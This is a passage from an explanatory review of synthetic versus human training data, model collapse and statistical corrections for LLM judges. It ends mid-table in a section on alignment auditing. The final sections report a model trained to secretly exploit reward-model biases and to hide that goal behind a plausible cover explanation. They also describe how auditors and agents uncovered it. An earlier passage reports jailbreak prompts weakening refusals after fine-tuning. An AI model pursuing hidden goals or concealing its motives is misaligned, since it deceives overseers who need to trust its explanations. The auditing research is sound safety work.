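For nearly every model and task, mixing human and synthetic data did worse than using the better of the two alone. Llama's win rate on summaries was between 0.52 and 0.56 with every mixture, compared with 0.59 with only human data and 0.72 with only synthetic data. Qwen came closest to an exception on helpfulness, where one of two runs slightly beat the best human result at some splits, but the average of the two runs didn't.

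A lack of human data can't explain this, because the 99/1 mixture contained 99 per cent of the human pairs in the all-human dataset. Adding the synthetic pairs must have changed what the models learned from the human ones. The researchers suggest that a mixture dilutes the better source. The summary lengths suggest a more complicated explanation, because models trained on mixtures wrote only 37 tokens on average, compared with 213 for models trained on human data and 92 for those trained on synthetic data.

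The comparison was slightly unfair to the mixtures, since each had to beat the best result from a pure source at any budget. It also covered only one way of combining human and synthetic data, which was to train on both in a single run. People could instead contribute in other ways, such as by correcting synthetic labels.

### Replacing part of a fixed total

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on mixtures of human and synthetic examples, changing the synthetic share while keeping the total number of examples the same. They used eight datasets for checking facts and answering questions about a text. To make the synthetic examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo read a human-written text, such as a news story, and wrote either a claim with a verdict or a question with an answer.

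Replacing up to 90 per cent of the human examples with synthetic ones did little harm on any dataset, but replacing the rest sharply reduced performance. With 5,000 examples in all, models did noticeably better when 125 of them (2.5 per cent) were human than when none were. The same pattern appeared when GPT-4 generated the synthetic examples and when a different model was fine-tuned.

Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it would take to match 200 extra human ones. Performance rose with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic data, so each equal gain required multiplying the dataset by the same factor. For example, if every doubling adds one point and 200 human examples add three points, matching them takes three doublings. Someone with 1,000 synthetic examples would need 7,000 more, and someone with 10,000 would need 70,000 more.

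On WANLI, a dataset about whether one statement follows from another, the answer was more than 17,000. The paper gives a break-even price ratio of 73 but states it the wrong way round. Human examples are the better buy if each costs less than about 73 times as much as a synthetic one. In the budget study, a human pair cost about 127 times as much as a synthetic one for helpfulness and 67 times as much for summaries. If the break-even ratio there were like WANLI's, synthetic data would be the better buy for helpfulness and human data for summaries. Ashok and May warn against taking the numbers literally because they were extrapolated from a fitted curve.

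The test questions came from the same human datasets as the human training examples, so the 125 human examples may help partly by showing the model the kind of answer that scores well. For example, synthetic answers were longer than human ones in all four question-answering datasets, and a long answer can be correct but still fail a test that requires the exact wording.

### Why a third synthetic can work in pretraining

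The most favourable results for mixtures come from pretraining, in which a model learns to continue ordinary text before any fine-tuning. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Their human data was unfiltered web text. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic data by rewriting web pages as clear prose or as questions and answers, and by writing new textbook chapters from keywords.

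Models trained on rewritten pages alone learned no faster than models trained on web text alone. But with large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text predicted unseen text as accurately as the web-text models after a fifth to a tenth of the training. Models trained on textbooks alone did clearly worse than the web-text models. Those trained on a mixture with one-third textbooks overtook the web-text models after about 20 billion tokens, but those trained on a mixture with two-thirds textbooks never did.

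Kang and colleagues estimate that the best share of rewritten text is about 30 per cent. The figure is approximate because their detailed search tested 20 and 50 per cent but nothing between them, and their main experiments tested 33 and 67 per cent. A bigger generator didn't necessarily help. Pages rewritten by Llama 3 8B were more useful than those from the 3B version, but pages from the 70B version were no more useful than those from the 8B, and sometimes less.

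| | Banerjee and colleagues | Ashok and May | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Preference training | Fine-tuning for one task | Pretraining |
| Held fixed | Money | Number of examples | Amount of text |
| Synthetic text | Invented conversations and posts | Questions and claims about human texts | Rewritten web pages, new textbooks |
| Synthetic share in mixtures | 56–87% for helpfulness, 40–78% for summaries | Up to 97.5% | 0.5–67% |
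| Measure | A language model's preference | Correct answers on human test sets | Prediction of unseen text |
| Best result | One source alone | Human data, with little loss up to 90% synthetic | About one-third synthetic |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how each study measured success. A model needs to handle many subjects and styles to predict unseen text well, and a mixture of human and synthetic data covers more of them than either alone. A judge comparing two answers may instead prefer a consistent style, which a mixture can disrupt. On tests with human answers, a model scores better if it knows the conventions of those answers, which a few human examples can teach.

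The quality of the human data also matters. Kang and colleagues compared synthetic text with unfiltered web pages and likened rewriting such pages to aggressive cleaning. Instructed annotators produced HelpSteer3, so there is less to clean up.

The synthetic data differed too. A rewritten web page keeps information from a person, and a question about a news story is based on that story, but an invented conversation contains only what the generator could make up. This would explain why invented textbooks did worse than rewritten pages, but not why invented posts were so effective for training on summaries. Separating these causes would require scoring the same trained models on all three measures.

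### Model collapse

All these experiments used a single round of synthetic data. Losing human data could matter more if successive models are each trained on the output of the one before.

Suppose nine out of ten explanations in a training set sound certain and one expresses doubt about the feature. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes ten new explanations. The chance that none of them expresses doubt is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35 per cent. If that happens and the next model trains only on those ten, it can't express doubt because it has never seen an example. If doubt survives, it can still disappear in a later round. Eventually all the explanations will be of one kind, with a 90 per cent chance that they all sound certain and a 10 per cent chance that they all express doubt.

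Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. Rare kinds of text disappear in the early stage. By the late stage, the model's output hardly resembles the original data and often varies much less. Real models add errors of their own because they never learn the proportions perfectly.

The researchers demonstrated this by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles and then on its own output over several generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Without the original articles, later models had higher perplexity on real articles and began to write text that the first model would never have written. When every generation kept a random 10 per cent of the original data, the decline was minor.

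The result depends heavily on discarding the old data. If the ten original explanations stay in the training set when the ten new ones are added, at least one of the twenty still expresses doubt. Such explanations may become rarer in later rounds, but they can't disappear.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set of stories, and trained the next model from scratch. Prediction got worse with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or improved when the new stories were added to the old ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so keeping a fixed set of originals protected the models even though no human had written those stories.

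Adding data also makes the training set larger. As a control, the researchers replaced the old stories with an equally large set of new ones, and the models still got worse, but more slowly. The mathematics for simple linear models shows the same order. With the first model's error as 1, the error after several generations is:

| Models trained in sequence | Replace the data | Replace it with ever larger synthetic sets | Keep everything and add |
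|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The last column is the running sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites an older result that an estimate from synthetic data alone has twice the variance of one from the real data used to generate the synthetic data. This matches the start of the second column.

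In an experiment with pictures of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that even when they added data, error still rose slowly and the later models stopped producing details such as glasses.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is much more pessimistic, but it makes a different comparison. It holds the total amount of data fixed and proves, for a simplified model, that a mixture generally does worse than real data alone unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Both results can be true, since adding 1,000 synthetic examples to 1,000 human ones may be harmless, while replacing 500 of the human ones with synthetic ones may not be.

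Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the research, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare data. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group counted this as collapse and another as evidence against it. Schaeffer and colleagues take the loss of rare data seriously, but argue that the most catastrophic predictions are unrealistic because developers keep collecting data and rarely delete it. Schaeffer also worked on the experiments with children's stories, so the two papers aren't independent.

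More recent work concerns how much human data is needed to prevent collapse. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that any fixed share of real data above zero is enough when repeatedly estimating the average and spread of a bell curve. However, the estimate of the average improves more slowly as that share gets smaller, so a tiny share may be of little use in practice. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small fixed shares are not enough, and treats the necessary amount as an open question.

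One alternative is to synthesise only part of each text. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) describes running a language model over human text and replacing only the tokens the model can easily predict, which preserves rare words. In "the feature responds to Cornish place names", the model might replace "to" but would keep "Cornish".

### Several source models instead of one

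If one model's output has too little variety, drawing on several models may help. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, using a dataset of about 15,000 questions and human-written answers. They had Llama 3.1 answer the same questions, then four different models each answer some of them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on the human answers, the answers from Llama alone, or the answers from all four models.

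The models' answers were about three times as long as people's on average, but less varied in their wording. To see how each kind of training affected Llama's output, the researchers measured the output's perplexity, which is higher when the original Llama assigns the text a lower probability. The table shows the averages for the 8-billion-parameter version.

| Training data | Perplexity of the output |
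|---|---|
| None (the original Llama) | 1.30 |
| Answers from Llama | 1.26 |
| Answers from four models | 1.38 |
| Answers from people | 2.68 |

Training Llama on answers from Llama models made it slightly more predictable, and training it on answers from four models made it slightly less predictable. Human answers had a far larger effect than either. Using several models' answers also made Llama better at predicting human text, but training the 8-billion-parameter version on Llama answers alone made it worse. The variety of meaning changed much less than the variety of wording.

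Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Schaffelder and Gatt gave the fine-tuned models harmful requests, combined with prompts designed to bypass their safeguards. A judge rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and, separately, for quality. Responses that score at least 4 on both are the most worrying, because they are harmful and usable.

For Llama 8B, 39 per cent of responses were of this kind. The version trained only on answers from a small Llama model produced 36 per cent of these, compared with 25 per cent if the four versions had equal shares. Models trained on human answers also lost their safeguards, but many of their harmful responses were low quality. Using data from several source models wasn't always safer. For Llama 70B, it led to more dangerous responses as the source models got larger. The researchers suggest that large models may refuse in different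 ways, giving the trained model conflicting examples.

These comparisons don't isolate variety as the cause, because data from four models also mixes the models' styles and safety training, as Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge. They fine-tuned only Llama and used only supervised fine-tuning.

### Do judges favour synthetic text?

The ratings of harm and quality came from Llama 3.1 70B, and the same study gives reason to doubt that such a judge treats human writing fairly. Schaffelder and Gatt collected five summaries of each of 100 news articles, one by a person and four by models. Versions of Llama compared the summaries in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers define pro-synthetic bias as the average preference for the models' summaries minus the average preference for the human ones.

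The untuned 70B judge had a bias of 0.620, and the highest possible score with five summaries per article is 0.625, so the judge almost never preferred the human summary. Converting the published scores in this way gives the average preference for the human summary, where 50 per cent would mean no bias. The synthetic data in these rows came from small models.

| Judge's training data | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
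|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.4% |
| Answers from Llama | 21% | 2% |
| Answers from four models | 25% | 11% |
| Answers from people | 51% | 10% |

Human data appears to have removed the smaller judge's preference for the models' summaries. After training, that judge chose each author's summaries, including those of the four models, almost exactly half the time. It may have become fair or lost the ability to tell good summaries from bad ones, since a judge that always picked whichever summary came first would get the same result. The larger judge still strongly preferred the models' summaries, and human data reduced that preference no more than answers from four small models did.

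The word "bias" may also be too strong, because the score counts every preference for a model's summary as bias, even if that summary was better. Measuring bias alone would require human and synthetic summaries that independent readers considered equally good.

Still, a preference this strong could affect any study in which a language model is the judge. It could help explain why Schaffelder and Gatt's human-trained models scored low on quality. In the budget study, the judge scored only responses from trained models, so a general preference for model-written text would have raised all their win rates. The judge would have distorted the comparison only if it preferred the style of models trained on synthetic data.

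That is plausible, because Llama's output was far more predictable after training on synthetic answers than on human ones, and Schaffelder and Gatt cite earlier work linking judges' preference for their own text to low perplexity. Banerjee and colleagues used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, as the judge, but much of the text that is predictable to one language model is likely to be predictable to another.

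Banerjee and colleagues checked their judge by having two of the researchers label 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72 and 76 per cent of the time, and they agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time. On summaries, the judge agreed with them 78 and 66 per cent of the time, and they agreed with each other 60 per cent of the time.

These percentages give the rate of disagreement but not its direction. Agreement of 76 per cent means 12 disagreements in 50. If the judge favoured the trained model in 10 of the 12 and the reference in the other 2, the win rate would be 16 points too high. A second model agreed with the judge on 84 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 66 per cent of summaries, but this doesn't rule out a bias shared by both models.

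The finding about small budgets would probably hold despite such a bias, since 76 human pairs are too few to teach a model much. The success of human data on helpfulness at $13,000 would probably hold too, since Llama and Qwen achieved it despite any bias against them. The gap in summaries is less certain, because a moderate bias could explain a difference like Llama's 0.72 against 0.59. People could settle this by comparing the two models' summaries without knowing which data each model had trained on.

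For a model that writes explanations, a high win rate even from an unbiased judge would be evidence only of plausibility.

### Tracing a behaviour to its data

Developers can sometimes explain a model's unexpected behaviour by reading the human data it was trained on. For example, models trained on the TL;DR dataset leave out the final full stop because the summaries in it often lack one. It is harder to find out why people made the choices recorded in a dataset. Banerjee and colleagues know that SHP's preferences came from Reddit votes, but not why readers voted as they did, and they offer three likely reasons for the dataset's failure without separating their effects.

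Synthetic data is easier to experiment on than human data. Banerjee and colleagues used fixed versions of open models and published their prompts, so anyone can change one instruction, regenerate the data and see whether the trained model still behaves the same way. Nobody can rerun a group of human annotators like this. But synthetic data also depends on the data used to train the generator. Ashok and May point out that the sources of that training data are poorly documented and that its biases can pass into the synthetic examples. Using an open model doesn't solve this if its developer has kept the training data private.

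Rewritten and partly edited texts are easier to trace, as long as developers keep the originals. Comparing the two versions shows whether a claim came from the person or the model. When the data comes from several models, developers also need to record which model wrote each example, so that they can remove one model's examples and retrain.

Training on a mixture of human and synthetic data can produce behaviour that neither kind produces alone. In the budget study, the mixture led to 37-token summaries, much shorter than those of models trained on only one kind, so examining the human pairs or the synthetic pairs separately might not reveal the cause.

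Web text is the hardest to trace because nobody has labelled which parts of it came from models. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, notes that earlier studies of model collapse give no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection contains any model output. Developers who train on such a collection may mistake the output of earlier models for human data.

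## Correcting many synthetic labels with a few human ones

Banerjee and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture of human and synthetic pairs usually did worse than models trained on the better source alone at the same dollar cost. Developers can instead use a few hundred human labels to estimate how far a language model's labels are off on average, then correct the average of thousands of synthetic labels. They can also have people label the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong.

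### Adding the average difference

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a verbalizer's explanations are faithful. People can test an explanation by changing the input it names as the cause and running the model again, but this takes time. An LLM judge can read thousands of explanations for a few dollars, but it will accept some unfaithful ones because they sound right.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) set out in a paper of that name, uses both. The judge labels a large set, and people and the judge both label a small random sample. With 1 for "faithful" and 0 for "unfaithful":

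corrected average = judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − judge's label) on the small sample

Say the judge calls 80 per cent of 10,000 explanations faithful. People then test 200 others, which the judge also labels:

| | People: faithful | People: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: faithful | 136 | 28 |
| Judge: unfaithful | 4 | 32 |

People accept 140 of the 200, or 70 per cent, and the judge accepts 164, or 82 per cent. The average difference is −12 points, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 12 = 68 per cent.

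The uncertainty has two sources, the small sample and the large one. In the small sample, the difference between the labels is −1 in 28 cases, +1 in 4 and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 32/200 − 0.12² = 0.1456. The variance of the judge's labels in the large set is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error is:

√(0.1456 ÷ 200 + 0.16 ÷ 10,000) = 0.027, or 2.7 points

The 200 human labels alone have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore 63 to 73 per cent with the correction and 64 to 76 per cent with the human labels alone. If the developer relied only on the judge, the interval would be much narrower, at 79 to 81 per cent, but it would almost certainly miss the true value.

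The method doesn't assume that the judge is accurate, but it does assume that the 200 explanations are a random sample from the same population as the 10,000, and that the judge is independent of that sample. If the developer rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with people on those 200 cases, the measured error will be too small. The method also treats the human labels as correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues call such labels the gold standard, and in the scientific problems they discuss, these are often experimental measurements.

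### Why the gain is modest

Adding the judge's labels reduces the standard error from 3.2 to 2.7 points. Without the judge, the same reduction would take 282 human labels, about 80 more than the 200 used. Judging a million more explanations would hardly help, because 98 per cent of the remaining variance comes from the sample of 200.

The gain depends on how much the difference between the human and synthetic labels varies compared with the human labels. Here the variances are 0.1456 and 0.21, which aren't far apart. If people and the judge disagreed on only 4 of the 200 cases, two in each direction, the standard error would fall to 1.1 points, about what 1,800 human labels alone would give.

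Inconsistent errors are more of a problem than large ones. If explanations had scores out of 100 and the judge always scored them 12 points too high, comparing one of its scores with a human's would be enough to measure the error. A judge that answers yes or no can't be wrong by a constant amount, so measuring its error takes many comparisons.

With a poor judge, the correction can be worse than ignoring the judge altogether. A judge that tossed a coin would raise the standard error in the example to 4.8 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with a number λ that sets how much weight the judge gets:

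corrected average = human average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the small sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best value for the example is about 0.7, which gives 70 + 0.7 × (80 − 82) = 68.6 per cent, with a standard error of 2.6 points. The judge rated the 200 explanations slightly higher than the 10,000, so the small sample was probably a little better than average and the human figure of 70 per cent is probably a little too high.

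Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate at a task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of correcting the judge's labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Suppose a model and its judge each get 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Among 1,000 of the model's answers, the judge rejects 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones, so a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. Combining 100 human labels with unlimited labels from this judge would give an estimate of the model's accuracy only as precise as one from 164 human labels alone.

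In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, using a model as a judge rarely reduced the number of human labels needed by more than half, and did so only when the best available models judged much weaker ones. Their proof concerns judges of answers, but a similar limit may apply to a judge of explanations if it has no more information about the target model than the verbalizer does.

Tests on real preferences have also been discouraging. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used Chatbot Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 and three rival models. It used a random tenth of the human votes, about 40 to 50 per pair of models, to correct labels from GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2. For some pairs, the 90 per cent confidence interval from the uncorrected labels never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data.

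The tuned correction's intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, and they were 27 to 30 points wide. But by the usual formula, 40 to 50 human votes alone would give a narrower interval, about 23 to 26 points wide. So the correction fixed the judges' bias but apparently did not reduce the number of human labels needed.

### When the small sample isn't random

Developers often reuse one set of human labels for later batches, in which the share of faithful explanations may differ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends another correction for this situation, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, as if it were a medical test. Sensitivity is the share of faithful explanations that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects. In the example, sensitivity is 136/140,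 or 97 per cent, and specificity is 32/60, or 53 per cent. The judge agrees with people 84 per cent of the time but accepts nearly half of the unfaithful explanations.

The formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, is:

corrected share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the 10,000 explanations, this gives 0.333 ÷ 0.505, or 66 per cent. The standard error is about 4.8 points, so the estimate is less precise than one from the 200 human labels alone. Dividing by 0.505 roughly doubles any error in the numerator, and a worse judge magnifies errors more. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge is no better than guessing and the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists a judge that beats random guessing among the formula's assumptions. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that with large random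 samples and an imperfect judge, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than this formula.

Lee and colleagues' correction has an advantage when the samples differ. If the 200 explanations had come from an older verbalizer and only half were faithful, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would have accepted 72 per cent of them, 22 points too many. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 22 points from 80 and give 58 per cent. The Rogan-Gladen formula would still give 66 per cent, because it uses only the two error rates, which haven't changed.

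Lee and colleagues also asked when a judge with this correction gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone. If half of the answers are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, it must be right at least 85 per cent of the time. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges tested was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was already good enough. Lee and colleagues recommend publishing a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both samples, which judge-based evaluations typically leave out.

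### Comparing two methods with one judge

A correction can fail badly if the judge's error rates differ between the methods being compared. Suppose method A writes clumsy explanations and method B writes polished ones. The judge accepts 95 per cent of the faithful explanations from both methods, but it rejects half of A's unfaithful explanations and only a fifth of B's. The developer measures these rates only for A and uses them to correct both results.

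| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly faithful | 70% | 60% |
| Accepted by the judge | 81.5% | 89% |
| After correction with A's error rates | 70% | 87% |

Method A is 10 points better, but the judge puts B ahead by 7.5 points, and the correction increases B's lead to 17 points.

Fiedler (2026) found such a reversal in real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Fiedler scores a judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.09 when judging Gemma's answers and 0.38 when judging Qwen's, and a comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. In mathematics, the judge's scores for the two models were closer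 together and the corrections worked fairly well.

In Fiedler's simulations, sharing error rates between models could also be worse than using no correction. Prediction-powered inference was much more stable, but it had a separate human sample for each model. Fiedler advises measuring the judge's quality for every model, with a confidence interval, before deciding whether to share a correction. If the interval for the difference between models includes zero, that still doesn't prove that sharing is safe. These checks require human labels for every model, which removes much of the expected saving.

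A judge's error rates seem likely to differ between explanation methods, because a verbalizer trained on short answers writes very differently from a natural language autoencoder. If people have checked the judge on one method, they would need to check it again on the other.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

When people label a random sample, most of their labels go to cases that the judge already gets right. Routing sends them the cases where their label is likely to change something. To improve a training set, the person's label can simply replace the judge's, but using the same labels to estimate an average takes more care.

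The method in *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) gives each case a probability of going to a person, in proportion to the judge model's uncertainty. For a yes-or-no label, uncertainty is twice the probability that the judge assigns to the less likely answer. A case where the judge is 95 per cent sure has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one where it is 60 per cent sure has an uncertainty of 0.8, so the second is eight times as likely to go to a person. The judge can stay fixed throughout, or developers can retrain it as human labels come in.

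Labels chosen this way over-represent difficult cases, so the developer has to weight each human correction by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose the judge's confidence is high for 7,000 of the 10,000 explanations and low for the other 3,000. The developer has people check 50 of the high-confidence cases and 150 of the low-confidence ones.

| | Judge sure | Judge unsure |
|---|---|---|
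| Explanations | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Checked by people | 50 | 150 |
| Explanations that each check represents | 140 | 20 |
| Judge wrongly said "faithful" | 1 | 63 |
| Judge wrongly said "unfaithful" | 1 | 3 |

If the developer treats the 200 checks as a random sample, the average difference is: 

(4 − 64) ÷ 200 = −0.3, or −30 points

The estimate then falls to 50 per cent. This is far too low, because three quarters of the checks came from the unsure cases, which are the hardest for the judge. With weights, these cases contribute (3 − 63) × 20 = −1,200 explanations, and the errors in the sure cases cancel out. Dividing −1,200 by 10,000 gives a correction of −12 points, which brings the estimate back to 68 per cent.

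The standard error is now about 2.4 points, compared with 2.7 for a random sample of the same size. Zrnic and Candès report much larger savings on data from opinion research, the census and protein studies, where their method could save over 80 per cent of the labels the classical approach needed.

Routing can also make the estimate worse if people check too few of the cases where the judge is sure, because a single error found there can distort the result. In the example, finding one more wrong "faithful" among the sure cases would lower the estimate by 1.4 points, compared with only 0.2 among the unsure cases. If people check none of the sure cases, no weighting can help, because the data doesn't show how often the judge is wrong when it is sure.

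*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy. This risk is particularly relevant to explanations because a judge may be most confident about a false one that sounds sensible, such as the one about the leaking boiler.

DECODE, which spreads a few experts' labels over thousands of features, also chooses many ambiguous cases for people to judge. Its classifier's low scores on those cases therefore can't be used to estimate its accuracy on all features. Oikarinen and colleagues avoided this problem in their crowd ratings by using importance sampling, which relies on the same kind of weights.

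### What 186 hand-graded descriptions support

Researchers often check a judge on a small human-labelled sample, report the agreement rate, and then use the judge's labels as they are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they measured evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. Their judge, a language model, decided whether each description from the natural language autoencoder referred to a test or only described the format or subject of a task. For example, "GPQA-style question", which names a science benchmark, counted as awareness, but "Indian chemistry exam format" didn't. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and found 97 per cent agreement with the judge.

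That is five or six disagreements. If the 186 descriptions were a random sample, the true rate of agreement is probably between 93 and 99 per cent. This is good evidence that the grader applied the researchers' definition much as they would have.

It is weaker evidence about the percentages the grader produced. If only 3 per cent of descriptions mentioned a test, a grader that never flagged anything would also agree with people 97 per cent of the time. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with 97 per cent agreement, an average can generally be up to 3 points too high or too low. Many comparisons between models depend on smaller differences.

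Small errors also add up, because the researchers flagged a response if the grader flagged any of its 50 descriptions. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 per cent of descriptions, independently of one another, it would flag 39 per cent of responses with no real mention of a test. The false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations must be far lower, at most about 1 in 5,000, since the grader flagged fewer than 1 per cent of those conversations. But it could be higher on benchmarks, where the researchers found it hard to tell a reference to a test from a description of an exam question. To correct the figure for one benchmark, people would have to grade all 50 descriptions for each response in a random sample, which is 5,000 descriptions for a sample of 100.

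Even perfect agreement between the researchers and the grader wouldn't show that Opus suspected a test. Both read the same descriptions, so if the autoencoder wrongly produced the words "this is a safety evaluation context", both would count them as awareness. Nobody can observe what Opus believes, so the human labels are no closer to it than the grader's are. Prediction-powered inference would give a better estimate of how often the descriptions mention a test, but not of how often Opus suspects one.

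The same limit applies to the 68 per cent in the worked example. People tested those 200 explanations by changing the input and running the model again, so 68 per cent estimates the share of explanations that would pass that test. If people had only read the explanations, the same arithmetic would have estimated the share that people find convincing.

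## Investigations of models with a planted hidden goal

A few human labels can correct a judge only if people can find out the right answers. They usually can't when a model has a hidden goal, because nobody has a record of the model's goals. Researchers can create such a record by training a goal into a model themselves. In an auditing game, they give this model to investigators who don't know the goal and see whether the investigators find it.

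### A model that tries to please reward models

Several studies use a model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built at Anthropic for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). It is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden goal is to do whatever it believes reward models score highly. This is the model that named chocolate as the best ingredient for soup.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. In the first, the model learned from synthetic documents about a fictional research paper attributed to the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring responses lower when they advise seeing a doctor. In the second stage, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing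 so.

The other five biases can be used to test whether the model learned a general goal or just 47 separate habits. Only a model that aims to please reward models would be expected to act on a bias it had only read about. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and ran a similar test. After DPO, their model also exploited biases that they had left out of the DPO training. A version trained only with supervised fine-tuning generalised less well. The test matters because researchers know what they trained a model to do, but the model may learn something else from the same training.

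One of the invented biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to responses that admit to flaws caused by RLHF, so hiding the goal is part of pursuing it. Before it was trained to conceal the goal, the Llama model was open about its habits. When asked why it had given a figure about photosynthesis both as a percentage and as odds, it attributed this to biases in reward models and mentioned the Oxford study. After the training, it answered that odds were simply a helpful way to express probabilities. The training record supports the first explanation, although the second sounds more natural.

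### Three of four human teams

Four teams of people investigated the original model without knowing its goal. Three of them found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). According to a United Nations University summary, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped the auditors link the model's odd outputs to specific training data. The SAE in that investigation was trained on the synthetic documents, so it could have features for their contents.

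The result shows that people with interpretability tools can uncover a hidden goal, at least when they also have access to the data used to plant it. But four attempts are too few to estimate the success rate with any precision. Three succeeded, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 19 to 99 per cent.

Four teams are also too few to show which tool made the difference. Suppose three teams had a tool that the fourth lacked, and only the fourth failed. If the tool was useless and one team was going to fail anyway, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without the tool. Differences in skill between the teams could produce the same pattern.

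Investigators can also get evidence without interpretability tools. One method has the model continue a plain text that describes the assistant's strange behaviour from outside and breaks off at "The root cause of these behaviors is that". The original model's continuations revealed something about reward-model biases 11.4 per cent of the time. The method almost never worked on the Llama version after that model had learned to conceal its goal, so success may depend on details of the concealment training.

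People can't usefully repeat the game once they know the hidden goal, and expert auditors are hard to recruit in large numbers. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the people with language-model agents, which can start the same investigation repeatedly with no memory of the answer.

### Automated investigators

A single agent found the hidden goal 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. If each attempt independently had a 13 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 43 per cent of the time with four attempts and 75 per cent of the time with ten. With more than about four attempts, then, the hard part is recognising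 the right answer among the wrong ones.

The researchers had used the same game while developing their agents, so these rates may be too high. The rates also can't be compared directly with the human result of three teams in four, because they are based on individual runs of an agent, whereas a team can discuss and discard its first idea.

The agents did well with an SAE trained on the synthetic documents but failed with one trained on text that didn't include them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the successful SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. In their 2026 version of the game, they trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) only on generic text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it didn't know about the 2025 paper. It could talk to the target and, in some conditions, search the training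 data.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, investigators succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the investigator asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and ran the NLA on the response. Some of the resulting descriptions described the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases. The SAE revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting it to the model's other habits.

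The best tool depended on which data the investigator could search.

| Training data available to search | Effect of the NLA | Effect of the SAE |
|---|---|---|
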